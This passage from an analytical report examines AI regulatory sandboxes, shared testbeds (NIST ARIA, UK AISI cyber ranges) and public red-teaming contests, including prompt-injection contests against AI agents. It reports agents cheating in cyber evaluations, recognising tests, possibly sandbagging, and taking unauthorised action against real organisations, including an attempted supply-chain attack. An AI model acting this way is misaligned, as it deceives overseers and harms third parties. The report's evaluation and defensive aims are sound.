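Without active safeguards, about 39 per cent of the notes in the shadow run showed possible signs of going beyond the product's intended purpose, such as a diagnosis in what should have been a record of the conversation. With safeguards, the share fell to 20 per cent. Since the defence against prompt injection had no significant effect there, most of the fall presumably came from the filter for hallucinations. The MHRA report does not give the number of notes, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. Even so, 20 per cent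 is a high rate for a product whose legal classification depends on staying within its intended purpose.

TORTUS also achieved a precision of 0.989. Precision normally means the share of a system's statements that are correct, which would leave 11 errors in every 1,000 statements. If a note contains 30 statements and the errors are independent, about 28 per cent of notes would contain at least one error. Precision doesn't measure omissions, so a note that leaves out a penicillin allergy could still score perfectly.

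Some of the Airlock's experts wanted fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians pointed out that they could not guarantee that accuracy in their own notes. Doctors' notes are the right comparison, but counting errors is not enough, because a wrong dose is much more dangerous than a misspelt name. The experts proposed combining the frequency of errors with their severity.

High accuracy may also weaken the human check on the remaining errors. Workshop participants expected doctors to read notes less carefully once they trusted the system. They suggested monitoring how long doctors spend on each note and how much they change it. These measures are indirect, since few changes may mean the note was good. A firm could test whether doctors are reading carefully by planting known errors in practice notes and recording how often doctors notice them.

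### What counts as an explanation

The two products that analyse tissue slides raised a harder problem, because the human answer may be wrong. According to figures presented at the workshop, Octopath detected 32 per cent more dividing cells than pathologists did, and a chemical stain suggested that many of the extra detections were real. If pathologists mark 100 cells and the system marks the same 100 plus 32 more, scoring it against the pathologists would count 24 per cent of its detections as false alarms, even if all 132 cells were dividing.

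An explanation can help a reviewer decide who is right. Panakeia linked PANProfiler's results to measurements of the tissue, such as the make-up of the tumour, so that a pathologist could check them. This is more useful than a heatmap, which highlights the areas of an image that influenced the model but does not show why they did.

The MHRA distinguishes between explanations for regulators, who need to know how the model works in general and where its limits are, and explanations for doctors, who need to know why it gave a particular result and when to overrule it. A single explanation is unlikely to meet both needs. The programme report recommends that developers design explanations with clinicians from the start, but it does not report a test of whether Panakeia's measurements helped doctors catch mistakes.

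### Monitoring and updates

Safe Summarisation offered a practical way to connect monitoring with updates. Its developer tracks measures such as the rate of hallucinations and the completeness of summaries. The developer can change a prompt or replace the underlying language model only if the new version stays within limits on the same measures. The team also found that when one language model was used to judge another's summaries, clinicians had to check the judgments.

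Setting the limits is difficult. Octopath's model found about 91 per cent of cancers, but this share varied noticeably from week to week, which the developer attributed to changes in the patients. Chance can produce similar swings. If a laboratory sees 50 cancers a week and the true rate stays at 91 per cent, an alarm that goes off below 85 per cent would still give about four false alarms a year. A much lower limit might miss a real decline.

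The problem is worse for Eye2Gene, because inherited eye diseases are rare and genetic tests often fail to confirm the diagnosis. For DeepX AI, an acceptable average result could hide poor results for people with darker skin. Workshop participants discussed whether the firm could use foreign data to correct such a gap when British data are scarce, but they did not settle how to prove that improving results for one group had not worsened them for another.

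DeepX AI's developer also asked whether an approved plan could let doctors gradually stop confirming its results, much as Doctronic's agreement in Utah reduces doctors' role in stages. The Airlock concluded that such a change could be significant even if the model stayed the same, because the case for its safety had relied partly on the doctor's check.

### What changed in the guidance

The programme report makes 31 recommendations, 13 of them to the MHRA. Those 13 include explaining when software becomes a medical device, how to choose accuracy measures for AI diagnostics, and when an update needs a new assessment. The report is not formal guidance.

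The closest thing to a change in the law is a set of draft regulations that appeared while the MHRA was preparing its report. They would give a legal basis to predetermined change control plans, which let a developer get approval in advance for specified updates. The draft regulations cover only products that an approved body, an independent assessor of medical devices, has to check. This excludes PANProfiler, even though it was the product used to test a real update.

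The Airlock was not the only influence on these draft rules. The MHRA had already published principles for such plans, and regulators in other countries were working on them too. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) describes how the Airlock could also influence regulation through a national commission on health-care AI, which receives the Airlock's findings and was due to recommend a new regulatory framework in 2026.

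Woodnewton, a research agency that evaluated the second phase, found participants very satisfied with how the programme worked. Their most consistent request was that it produce clearer guidance. One participant said the real value would come "when the learnings from Airlock are translated into guidance and regulation". The government has funded a three-year third phase at a cost of £3.6 million.

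### Computing power or supervision: the FCA's two AI schemes

The FCA offers two services for AI. The Supercharged Sandbox is for firms still experimenting, and its benefits include computing power, datasets and mentoring, according to the FCA's *AI Sprint summary*. AI Live Testing is for firms ready to use a system in the market. The FCA's information pack, *Supercharged Sandbox* (2025), describes the sandbox as having a "technical focus" and AI Live Testing as having a "governance focus".

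Suppose a bank is building a chatbot that advises people in debt. In the Supercharged Sandbox, it could run the chatbot on thousands of invented customers and count how often the advice breaks a rule. This would catch errors in arithmetic or in the chatbot's knowledge of the law, but only those that appear with the data supplied. It would not show whether anxious customers understand the advice, or whether staff step in when it is wrong. To learn this, the bank would need to test the chatbot with real customers, which requires safeguards and monitoring.

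The first group in AI Live Testing started in October 2025. Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms* names seven participants: NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows, Gain Credit, Homeprotect and Snorkl. They explored uses such as financial advice, debt resolution and complaint handling, with help from the FCA and its technical partner, Advai. A second group of eight firms began testing in April 2026, according to the FCA (2026).

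The regulator promised an evaluation report when it launched the service, and now plans to publish it in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, outsiders have no results for individual systems and do not know, for example, whether any of the 15 firms delayed or abandoned a product because of the tests.

Some lessons appeared earlier, in the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice published in October. It draws on both services but also on the FCA's ordinary supervision and its conversations with the industry, so not all of it can be credited to the tests. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) describes it as help with applying the existing rules, but David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, argues in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that it does little to clarify what the regulator expects.

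The FCA may also have learned more about common failings from ordinary supervision than from the test. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the regulator had detected problems with AI at more than 200 financial companies. Even if all 15 test participants were among them, they would make up less than 8 per cent of the total.

### Do sandboxes mainly teach regulators?

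Defenders of sandboxes can accept most of these limits and reasonably argue that the main benefit is what the regulator learns. One awkward product can be enough to show that a rule is unclear, so the regulator does not need a representative sample. In the Airlock's discussion of Numan's weight-loss product, for example, each feature seemed harmless, but participants began to see the product as a medical device once it combined a long memory, personal advice and clinical data. A regulator that reviewed each new feature separately could miss this.

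The growth in new firms that Hellmann and colleagues found may also reflect such learning. In one example they give, the FCA agreed that a British crowdfunding platform's investors could certify themselves through online tutorials and quizzes. Other firms then knew that the regulator would probably accept the same method. If sandbox tests produce many such precedents, much of the benefit goes to firms that never took part, and comparing participants with outsiders will not measure it.

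A regulator that runs a sandbox has an interest in saying that it learned something, so readers need a record to check that claim against. Before the test, the regulator would write down its question and the answer it expected. Afterwards, it would publish the result and name any rule or guidance it changed, kept or dropped as a consequence. A later check would show whether any change had worked. For TORTUS, the MHRA might have predicted that safeguards would keep 95 per cent of notes within the intended purpose. The result of 80 per cent would then have been a clear surprise, and readers could have looked for its effect on the agency's guidance.

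South Korea's Financial Services Commission published part of such a record in *Meaningful Improvements in Financial Services Made Possible by Financial Regulatory Sandbox* (2021). It counted 68 regulations connected with its sandbox, of which it had improved 14 and was preparing changes to another 22. The other 32, nearly half, had no changes made or in preparation. These totals are more informative than a survey of satisfied participants, though they do not show that the sandbox caused the changes or that the new rules were better.

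The Airlock has published more of the record than the FCA's AI schemes have so far. It listed 14 questions or objectives for its seven products and reported what it learned, including results awkward for the developers. However, the programme report gives no expected answers and does not trace any adopted rule to a particular test. The FCA's coming evaluation could fill some of the gap for AI Live Testing if it separates the lessons of the 15 tests from those of ordinary supervision.

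The MHRA could complete its record with little effort during the third phase by publishing a table of the 13 recommendations it made to itself. The table would give the evidence behind each recommendation and either the date the MHRA acted on it or the reason it decided not to.

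## How shared testbeds are built and what they measure

In the British medical sandbox, each developer tested its own product in its own way, so the results do not show whether one note-taking tool is more reliable than another. A testbed allows such comparisons by giving different systems the same tasks and scoring them by the same rules. But small samples, missing comparisons and set-up mistakes have limited what the best-documented AI testbeds can show.

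### The parts of a testbed

A testbed for the invented hiring system would need six parts:

- **The system under test:** the exact version that employers can buy, with its usual settings.
- **The scenario:** a recruiter has to choose 20 people to interview from 1,000 applicants.
- **The users or simulated environment:** working recruiters, or software that imitates them.
- **The measure:** how often an applicant who took maternity leave misses an interview that an otherwise identical applicant gets.
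- **The reference result:** how often the same thing happens when recruiters work without the system.
- **The access rules:** who may enter a system, who sees the CVs beforehand and who may publish the scores.

The reference result, which shows how people perform without the system, is easy to forget. If the system unfairly rejects 3 per cent of applicants who took leave, an employer would want to know whether recruiters working without it unfairly reject 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

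Two government testbeds show how much these parts can vary. ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) is a programme of the US standards institute NIST. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for practising attacks.

| Part | ARIA's meal-planning test | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | A chatbot built on a language model | A language model with its cyber safeguards off |
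| Scenario | Suggest food that fits a person's diet | Break into a company's network |
| Users or environment | Scripted prompts, attackers and ordinary users | A well-secured network with nobody defending it |
| Measure | A risk score from 0 to 10 | Whether the model takes over the network |
| Reference result | None | An older model, which never succeeded |
| Access | Organisations could submit applications | AISI runs the tests itself |

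### What "public" can mean

A testbed can be public because governments pay for it, because any developer can use it, or because anyone can read its methods and results. It may be public in one of these ways and closed in the others. The European Union, for example, plans to fund a testing facility for generative AI. The call for bids, as copied by the consultancy Tikopro in *Testing GenAI4EU applications at scale and under real-world conditions*, lets only organisations from eligible countries use the infrastructure and the results.

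ARIA is more open. Taxpayers fund it, and NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) invited any organisation that could submit an application and follow the rules. NIST has also published its prompts, its questionnaires and some scores. But it labels the scored products only A, B and C, so outsiders can check the test but cannot look up a particular chatbot's score to verify a claim about it.

### ARIA's three levels of testing

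Five organisations submitted seven applications to the ARIA pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). NIST set three everyday tasks. An application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around someone's diet, or plan a trip without inventing facts. Failures on these tasks stood in for more serious risks: plot spoilers for revealing private or dangerous information, dietary mistakes for problems with personalisation such as harmful bias, and imaginary landmarks for confident falsehoods in general (NIST, 2025).

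In model testing, NIST sent each application a fixed list of prompts to check that it could do its job. The meal planner received eight, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including versions for a vegetarian, a guest with a nut allergy and someone whose preference for meat was "the more raw, the better".

In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* reports that 457 people enrolled in the online exercise, which was open to any adult living in the United States. NIST counted both giving out forbidden information and withholding permitted information as failures, so an application could not do well by refusing every question.

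In field testing, people used the applications for their own purposes, such as planning a meal they might cook. Afterwards they rated the answers and said how likely they were to follow the advice.

Seven annotators then judged the 508 conversations. They often found it hard to tell whether an application had broken a rule. In the uncalibrated judgments, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not decide 111 times. Of the yes and no answers, 29 per cent were yes, compared with 18 per cent in a separate set of 267 judgments that NIST calls calibrated. Unless the two sets covered very different conversations, the failure rate depended a good deal on how NIST handled its annotators' opinions.

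### How the meal planner scored 6.30

ARIA combines all this evidence in a measurement tree (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, *Branching Out*, 2025). The bottom level holds individual answers, converted to a scale from 0 to 10, and each higher level summarises the one below it. Higher scores mean a greater risk that the application is unreliable or unsuitable for its purpose.

For the meal planner's model test, annotators' answers produced five item scores, including 9.00 for basic functionality, 7.00 for response quality and 5.33 for broken rules. The score for the level is their average:

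(9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) / 5 = 6.30

Red teaming and field testing also included the opinions of the people who had used the application. NIST averaged those with the annotators' scores:

| Level | Annotators | Users | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 6.30 | none | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 |

NIST set the overall score at 6.30, the highest of the three level scores. Their average was 4.16. Taking the highest is defensible for a measure of risk, since good results in one test should not hide a serious problem in another. But it also lets one extreme result set the overall score, and extreme results are more likely with small samples. Here the highest score came from eight prompts about a barbecue, so the results from attackers and ordinary users did not affect the overall score.

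Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the high scores came from small samples. They suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, that the application may have handled isolated scripted questions badly, or that the prompts may not have resembled real meal planning. The pilot cannot show which explanation is right. If users missed the faults, 6.30 is the better warning, but if the prompts were unrealistic, 2.80 is closer to what customers would experience.

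A score can depend heavily on a few people. The television application's score of 4.29 came from field testing, where the typical user gave the midpoint of a seven-point scale for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. If the typical answer to each question had been one point better, the overall score would have fallen to 3.55. Only 19 field testers contributed to the three published trees. Even if none of them had been harmed, the true rate of harm among similar users could still be about 15 per cent.

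The scores for irrelevant information look oddly similar across the three applications. Annotators scored them 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and gave all three 4.69 in red teaming. A travel planner, a television guide and a meal planner could produce the same amount of irrelevant information, but the scores may reflect how NIST collected or processed the answers more than how the applications behaved. The whole category, which included other questions, was based on 65 annotations by two people.

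After testing ended, NIST also chose which questions would count towards the score. There is no sign that it chose them to favour anyone, but a test meant to support claims about safety should fix them beforehand. NIST says it may fix them in advance in future evaluations, and it is working on ways to show the uncertainty in each score. Greenberg and colleagues rule out using the pilot to rank models. Its main value is exposing the problems in designing such a test.

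### What became of ARIA

NIST has since moved towards helping other organisations run tests. In September 2026 it published an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which it describes as an outline of the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. A month earlier it had released a draft of a more general method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which sets out four stages for designing an assessment to suit an organisation's own goals.

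This could spread field testing much further than NIST could alone. But if a hospital and a bank each design their own test, nobody can compare their results, and comparison is the main reason to share a testbed. ARIA was also never meant to certify products, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. A company that follows the manual can say it used NIST's approach, but not that NIST found its product safe.

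### Europe's test farms and Singapore's matchmaking

The EU has put more money into physical test sites. Its Testing and Experimentation Facilities cover health care, manufacturing, farming and cities, and cost about €220 million. Their services include trials of medical imaging software, factory robots and robotic tractors. The cities network offers traffic-management platforms and digital twins, which are computer models of real places, according to Connected Automated Driving's *AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities for Smart Cities & Communities* (2026). Digital Watch's *AI-EFFECT builds EU testing facility for AI in critical energy infrastructure* describes a newer project that is building a facility for energy systems across four countries.

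Any technology supplier in Europe can use the facilities, according to LNE, the French national testing laboratory. They suit products whose faults depend on their surroundings, such as a robotic tractor that may steer perfectly in a simulation but get stuck in wet clay. *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, from the Berlin hospital Charité, describes one possible layout, with three to five large centres connected to smaller sites such as test farms. More sites give a better picture of real conditions, but a test on a dry field in Spain differs from one on a muddy field in Ireland. To compare two tractors tested at different farms, the operators would have to record soil and weather or run both tractors at both farms.

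The facilities mainly serve suppliers, which can use a bad result to improve a product before launch. But a customer or regulator could use the results for verification only if they saw the test report and knew whether the supplier had left out earlier failures.

In February 2025, Singapore's government and the AI Verify Foundation, which it set up to promote AI testing, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to test products already in use. The pilot paired 17 organisations that were deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair had to decide which failures mattered for its product and how to measure them. Suitable test data rarely existed, so the pairs often had to create it.

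The scheme became a standing Global AI Assurance Sandbox in July 2025. It is closer to a testbed than to a regulatory sandbox because it centres on technical testing rather than legal supervision. It fits each test closely to one product and gives up comparison between products, the opposite choice from ARIA's pilot. The testing firms may also not be fully independent, since one that hopes for more work from a client may be reluctant to publish an embarrassing result.

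### When the language or the budget changes the score

A shared test can give the same model different scores if testers run it differently. National AI institutes have carried out joint exercises partly to find out how much this matters. In an exercise led by Singapore in early 2025, they gave two models harmful requests in ten languages. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and the language models that graded the answers sometimes disagreed with human judges.

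Errors in automated marking make it harder to measure how a chatbot's safety differs between languages. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers 5 per cent of the time in both English and Swahili. An automated judge flags all of these, but it also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the safe answers in English and 10 per cent in Swahili. The measured failure rates would be 6.9 per cent in English and 14.5 per cent in Swahili, so the chatbot would seem about twice as likely to give harmful answers in Swahili. People who speak each language would have to check a sample of the judge's decisions to find out whether the difference came from the chatbot or the judge.

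According to AISI, the institutes later ran a joint exercise on AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Agents are harder to compare because they can keep working on a task for as long as the tester pays for computing. AISI found that raising the usual limits changed the agents' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the apparent speed of progress. If one institute stops an agent after an hour and another lets it run all day, they may report different abilities for the same model.

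How well a model appears to perform also depends on the measure chosen. AISI's earlier cyber range, The Last Ones, simulated a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. A reader could fairly say that the model succeeded 30 per cent of the time or that it got 69 per cent of the way on average. With only ten attempts, the true rate of complete success could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

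### Zero Energy

After models began to solve AISI's easier ranges, the institute built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no way in deliberately left by its designers. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

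This is strong evidence that the model can find and exploit weaknesses that nobody planted for it. It is much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed against real companies. Twelve runs are a good sample of the model's behaviour on this one network, but a company with different software might be much easier or harder to attack.

A mistake in the set-up also helped the model by giving it extra access. Repeating the test does not correct for this kind of error, because it affects every run. If the extra access let the model skip a step that it would otherwise complete 80 per cent of the time, its real success rate would be at most 80 per cent, even though it could have succeeded in all 12 runs. AISI could measure the effect by correcting the mistake and running the test again, which would cost little compared with building the network.

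Nobody was defending the network either. AISI wrote earlier in 2026 that its ranges in general lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts. A model in such a range can try one noisy attack after another, whereas a real security team might notice any step. If defenders had a 5 per cent chance of noticing each step of a 32-step attack, only about 19 per cent of attacks would finish unnoticed. A test without defenders cannot show whether they would stop the attacks they noticed.

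In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute explains that AISI automated its tests because it often has only a short time with a model before release and needs to learn as much as possible. Human defenders would have slowed the testing down.

OpenAI's safeguards were off as well, so the results do not show what a customer could do with the public version. This was reasonable for measuring ability, since an attacker might get round the safeguards or steal the model. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) both report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their defences. That advice is sound despite these reservations, because an organisation does not need an exact success rate to know that a new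 kind of attack has become possible.

### Leaks, tuning and cheating

A testbed can also lose its value after developers learn what is in it. If a model's training data include the test questions, the model may reproduce the answers without being able to solve similar problems. A model that can solve 60 per cent of a set of problems and has memorised the answers to a fifth of them will score 68 per cent.

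NIST has published every scripted prompt used in ARIA, so outsiders can see that the meal planner's score was based on prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs. But developers can now also tune their chatbots to do well on those prompts, so NIST would need new ones for another round.

Developers who can enter a test as often as they like can tune their models to it without seeing any of its questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions of its models on a popular chatbot ranking before releasing Llama 4. Luck usually inflates the highest of many scores. If 27 equally good versions each had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high.

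Greenberg and colleagues argue that measurement trees may reduce both problems, because the trees show how each score was produced and include the experience of real users. Improving strangers' opinions of a chatbot should be harder than having it memorise answers. However, the researchers have not yet tested whether the trees prevent tuning, and a developer could still train a chatbot to please annotators.

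AI agents can also exploit the test itself. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. This is a particular problem for a range like Zero Energy, where designers have not planted a route that they can check the model's actions against. Somebody has to read the record of each run to decide whether the model defeated the network's security or exploited a fault in the simulation.

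An agent may work out who is testing it. AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent work. This shows that an agent can recognise a test, but not that it then behaves differently. A model that recognised a test could, however, behave well only until a safety test ended, or deliberately fail a test of dangerous abilities. A high score on a test of dangerous abilities is therefore more convincing than a low one, provided the model did not cheat.

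### What better tests cost

Keeping the questions secret is the easiest protection against leaks, but it prevents outsiders from judging the quality of the questions. A testbed could publish each set after retiring it. It would then need a steady supply of new questions, as hard as the old ones so that scores from different years are comparable. Limiting how often a developer may enter, and publishing every attempt, would reduce tuning to the test with almost no extra work for the testbed, though some developers might refuse to take part.

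Adding defenders to a cyber range is far more expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took over five hours, so a team of three would have had to spend a combined total of at least 190 working hours watching all 12 runs. People also get tired and learn from earlier attacks, so the last run would not be the same test as the first. Defensive software would behave more consistently but be a less realistic opponent. A reasonable compromise would be to use software in every run and human defenders in a few.

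Making a test more realistic can put outsiders at risk. AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One of the models involved, Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. AISI has since tightened the security of its test environments. Stricter isolation protects the public, but it also removes the ordinary internet traffic and outside services that make a simulated company look real, so models may find it easier to recognise the test.

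The most direct way to check external validity is to compare test scores with what happens afterwards, as Froude did when he had a real warship towed at sea. NIST could follow several meal planners for a year and see whether those with high risk scores gave more users food they were allergic to. NIST would need the developers' complaint records and enough users to observe rare mistakes. If a dangerous suggestion occurred once in 10,000 meals, 30,000 meals per product would produce only about three cases for each, too few to tell most products apart.

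## Public contests that test many models or look for bias

A public contest offers prizes like a bug bounty, but gives everyone the same tasks and scoring rules, like a testbed. When a contest includes several models, the same crowd attacks all of them during the same weeks, so the models can be compared cleanly. Anthropic's jailbreak bounties allowed a less clean comparison because the questions and rewards changed between safeguards. Other contests focus on one model and ask the public to find harms its developer overlooked, such as bias.

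### Twitter's image-cropping contest

A bias bounty pays for evidence that a system treats some groups worse than others. Twitter ran an early one in 2021 on the model that cropped photos in users' feeds. The model predicted which part of a picture people would look at first, based on records of eye movements. Users had complained in October 2020 that it treated some people unfairly, and the company's own tests had confirmed this.

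Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter Twitter's bias bounty contest between 30 July and 6 August, according to the company's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021). Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) reports that the prizes totalled $7,000. Judges awarded different numbers of points for different kinds of harm, and graded each entrant's explanation as well as the code.

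Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports that the winner used a counterfactual test, which changes one feature of an input and keeps the rest the same, as with the paired CVs in the hiring example. It showed that the model favoured faces that were slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned. The second-placed entry showed that the model rarely picked out people with white hair in group photos, and the third-placed entry showed that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes.

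Like other bounty reports, these entries showed that the flaws existed but not how many users' photos they had affected. Twitter did not give the number of entries in its write-up, though it mentioned that several people reported similar harms.

Twitter had already made the main fix in May 2021, two months before the contest opened, when it began showing standard photos uncropped. After the contest, it promised to use the scoring rules in its own risk reviews. AlgorithmWatch objected in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that the company had opened a relatively unimportant algorithm, which outsiders could already test by posting pictures, and kept its post-ranking algorithm closed. The objection is fair, since a company risks little by exposing a model it is already phasing out. But the findings could help other companies, because the eye-tracking data were public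 and many image tools make similar predictions.

### DEF CON 2023: many people, little time

In August 2023, 2,244 people tested language models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks and that winners received a graphics card. Participants held more than 17,000 conversations with the models, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

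Contestants submitted 2,702 of their attempts for judging. ITPro Today reports that judges accepted 76 per cent of the submissions about faulty maths, 61 per cent of those about geographic misinformation and 45 per cent of those about legal misinformation.

These percentages are much higher than the models' error rates, because people mostly submitted conversations in which they thought the model had erred. Suppose 100 people ask a model to do a sum and it gets 10 of them wrong. If those 10 people submit, along with 3 who wrongly think they have caught a mistake, the judges accept 10 of the 13 submissions, or 77 per cent, although the model erred only 10 per cent of the time. At DEF CON, people made only about one submission for every six conversations.

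### DEF CON 2024: testing a model against its documentation

The 2024 event focused on how to report flaws in a single model, whereas the 2023 event looked for one-off prompts, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, 2024). The 2024 model was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

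Participants had to show that OLMo did not match its model card, a document that states what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers had deliberately written claims that no model could meet. A panel judged whether each flaw was significant, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the card.

One bad answer was usually not enough to contradict a model card. If a card says that a filter blocks 95 per cent of harmful requests, a single request getting through is consistent with the claim, but 40 of 200 randomly chosen harmful requests getting through would contradict it. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide failed attempts.

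Most early reports still described single jailbreaks. On the first day the panel began paying $50 for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. So many people sent in jailbreaks that the panel stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the day. One security engineer who had won some of the small awards was frustrated when jailbreaks stopped qualifying, but he kept working and eventually won $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid.

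A participant with a background in policy research asked OLMo for legal advice, because the card seemed to endorse every common use of a language model. OLMo gave advice that was wrong or invented, and the panel changed the card to exclude legal advice.

This event came closer than the others to verification, because it checked claims against evidence. It also showed that a developer can resolve a report by weakening the claim. OLMo could still give bad legal advice after the change. McGregor and colleagues expect the disclaimer to make harm much less likely among responsible users. This seems optimistic, since people who ask a chatbot about the law probably rarely read its model card.

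The panel also found an error of its own in the event's set-up. When the filter caught a harmful request, the set-up prompted OLMo to refuse instead of inserting a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, so some reports partly reflected the set-up.

### Two contests for AI agents

The company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants tried to make AI agents break their instructions in simulated jobs. In one scenario, they had to get an AI medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. Automated judges scored the attempts, and people at the institute handled appeals.

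*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants broke every model in every scenario. Instructions hidden in outside data worked almost five times as often as direct requests to the agent.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes the latest contest with full published results. The contest covered only prompt injection, and in most scenarios an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final reply.

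| | 2025 contest | Contest published in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Lowest success rate | 1.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Highest success rate | 6.5% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

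The tasks and rules differed too much for the two columns to show whether agents became safer. Success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. In the 2026 results, participants succeeded in 3.2 per cent of all their attempts but in 12.8 per cent of those they submitted for judging.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. They had also asked vendors to switch off extra filters around the models. They plan to repeat the contest regularly with new scenarios and the latest models.

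### Why raw counts cannot rank models

The simplest error in comparing models is to ignore the number of attempts. Gray Swan (2025), a summary of the first agent contest, lists 349 successful attacks on OpenAI's o3 and 2,415 on GPT-4o. But o3 joined late and faced only 13,958 attempts, compared with 100,109 for GPT-4o, so the success rates were nearly equal, at 2.50 per cent for o3 and 2.41 per cent for GPT-4o. Orion, an unidentified model, had the third-fewest successful attacks but one of the five highest success rates.

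Rates can also mislead if skilled attackers choose different targets from beginners. Suppose a contest includes two hiring systems, A and B, and B is harder for both experts and beginners to break. If the organisers offer a larger prize for breaking B, most of the experts may attack it, and B could then have the higher rate of successful attacks.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1,000 attempts, 10% succeed | 6,000 attempts, 8% succeed |
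| Beginners | 9,000 attempts, 2% succeed | 4,000 attempts, 1% succeed |
| Total successes | 280 | 520 |
| Overall success rate | 2.8% | 5.2% |

B looks almost twice as easy to break, even though each system received 10,000 attempts. If each group had split its attempts equally between the two systems, the rates would have been 4.8 per cent for A and 3.45 per cent for B.

Skill is very unevenly distributed in real contests. In 2025, the top ten participants were about 0.5 per cent of entrants but made at least 14 per cent of the successful attacks. In the 2026 results, one participant contributed 63 versions of a single attack, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Successes against two models rose sharply when participants discovered attacks that worked this widely.

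In its 2026 contest, Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant to spread effort more evenly across models. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. But participants could switch models at any time, so the attackers' skill and persistence may have differed between models. Assigning participants to models at random, with a fixed number of attempts each, would be a better basis for ranking, but it would probably also make the contest less fun and turn away some of the best attackers.

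Large differences between models are still informative. Effort alone is unlikely to explain the 17-fold gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the gap between o3 and GPT-4o is too small to mean anything.

### Replaying the same attacks on every model

Organisers can remove differences in effort by running a fixed set of attacks against every model. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks from the contest and tried them on 15 models, including two that had not taken part. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the hardest to break, with an attack success rate of 2.5 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the easiest to break in the contest, had a rate of 45 per cent, lower than Qwen3 VL 235B at 53 per cent and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier at 51 per cent.

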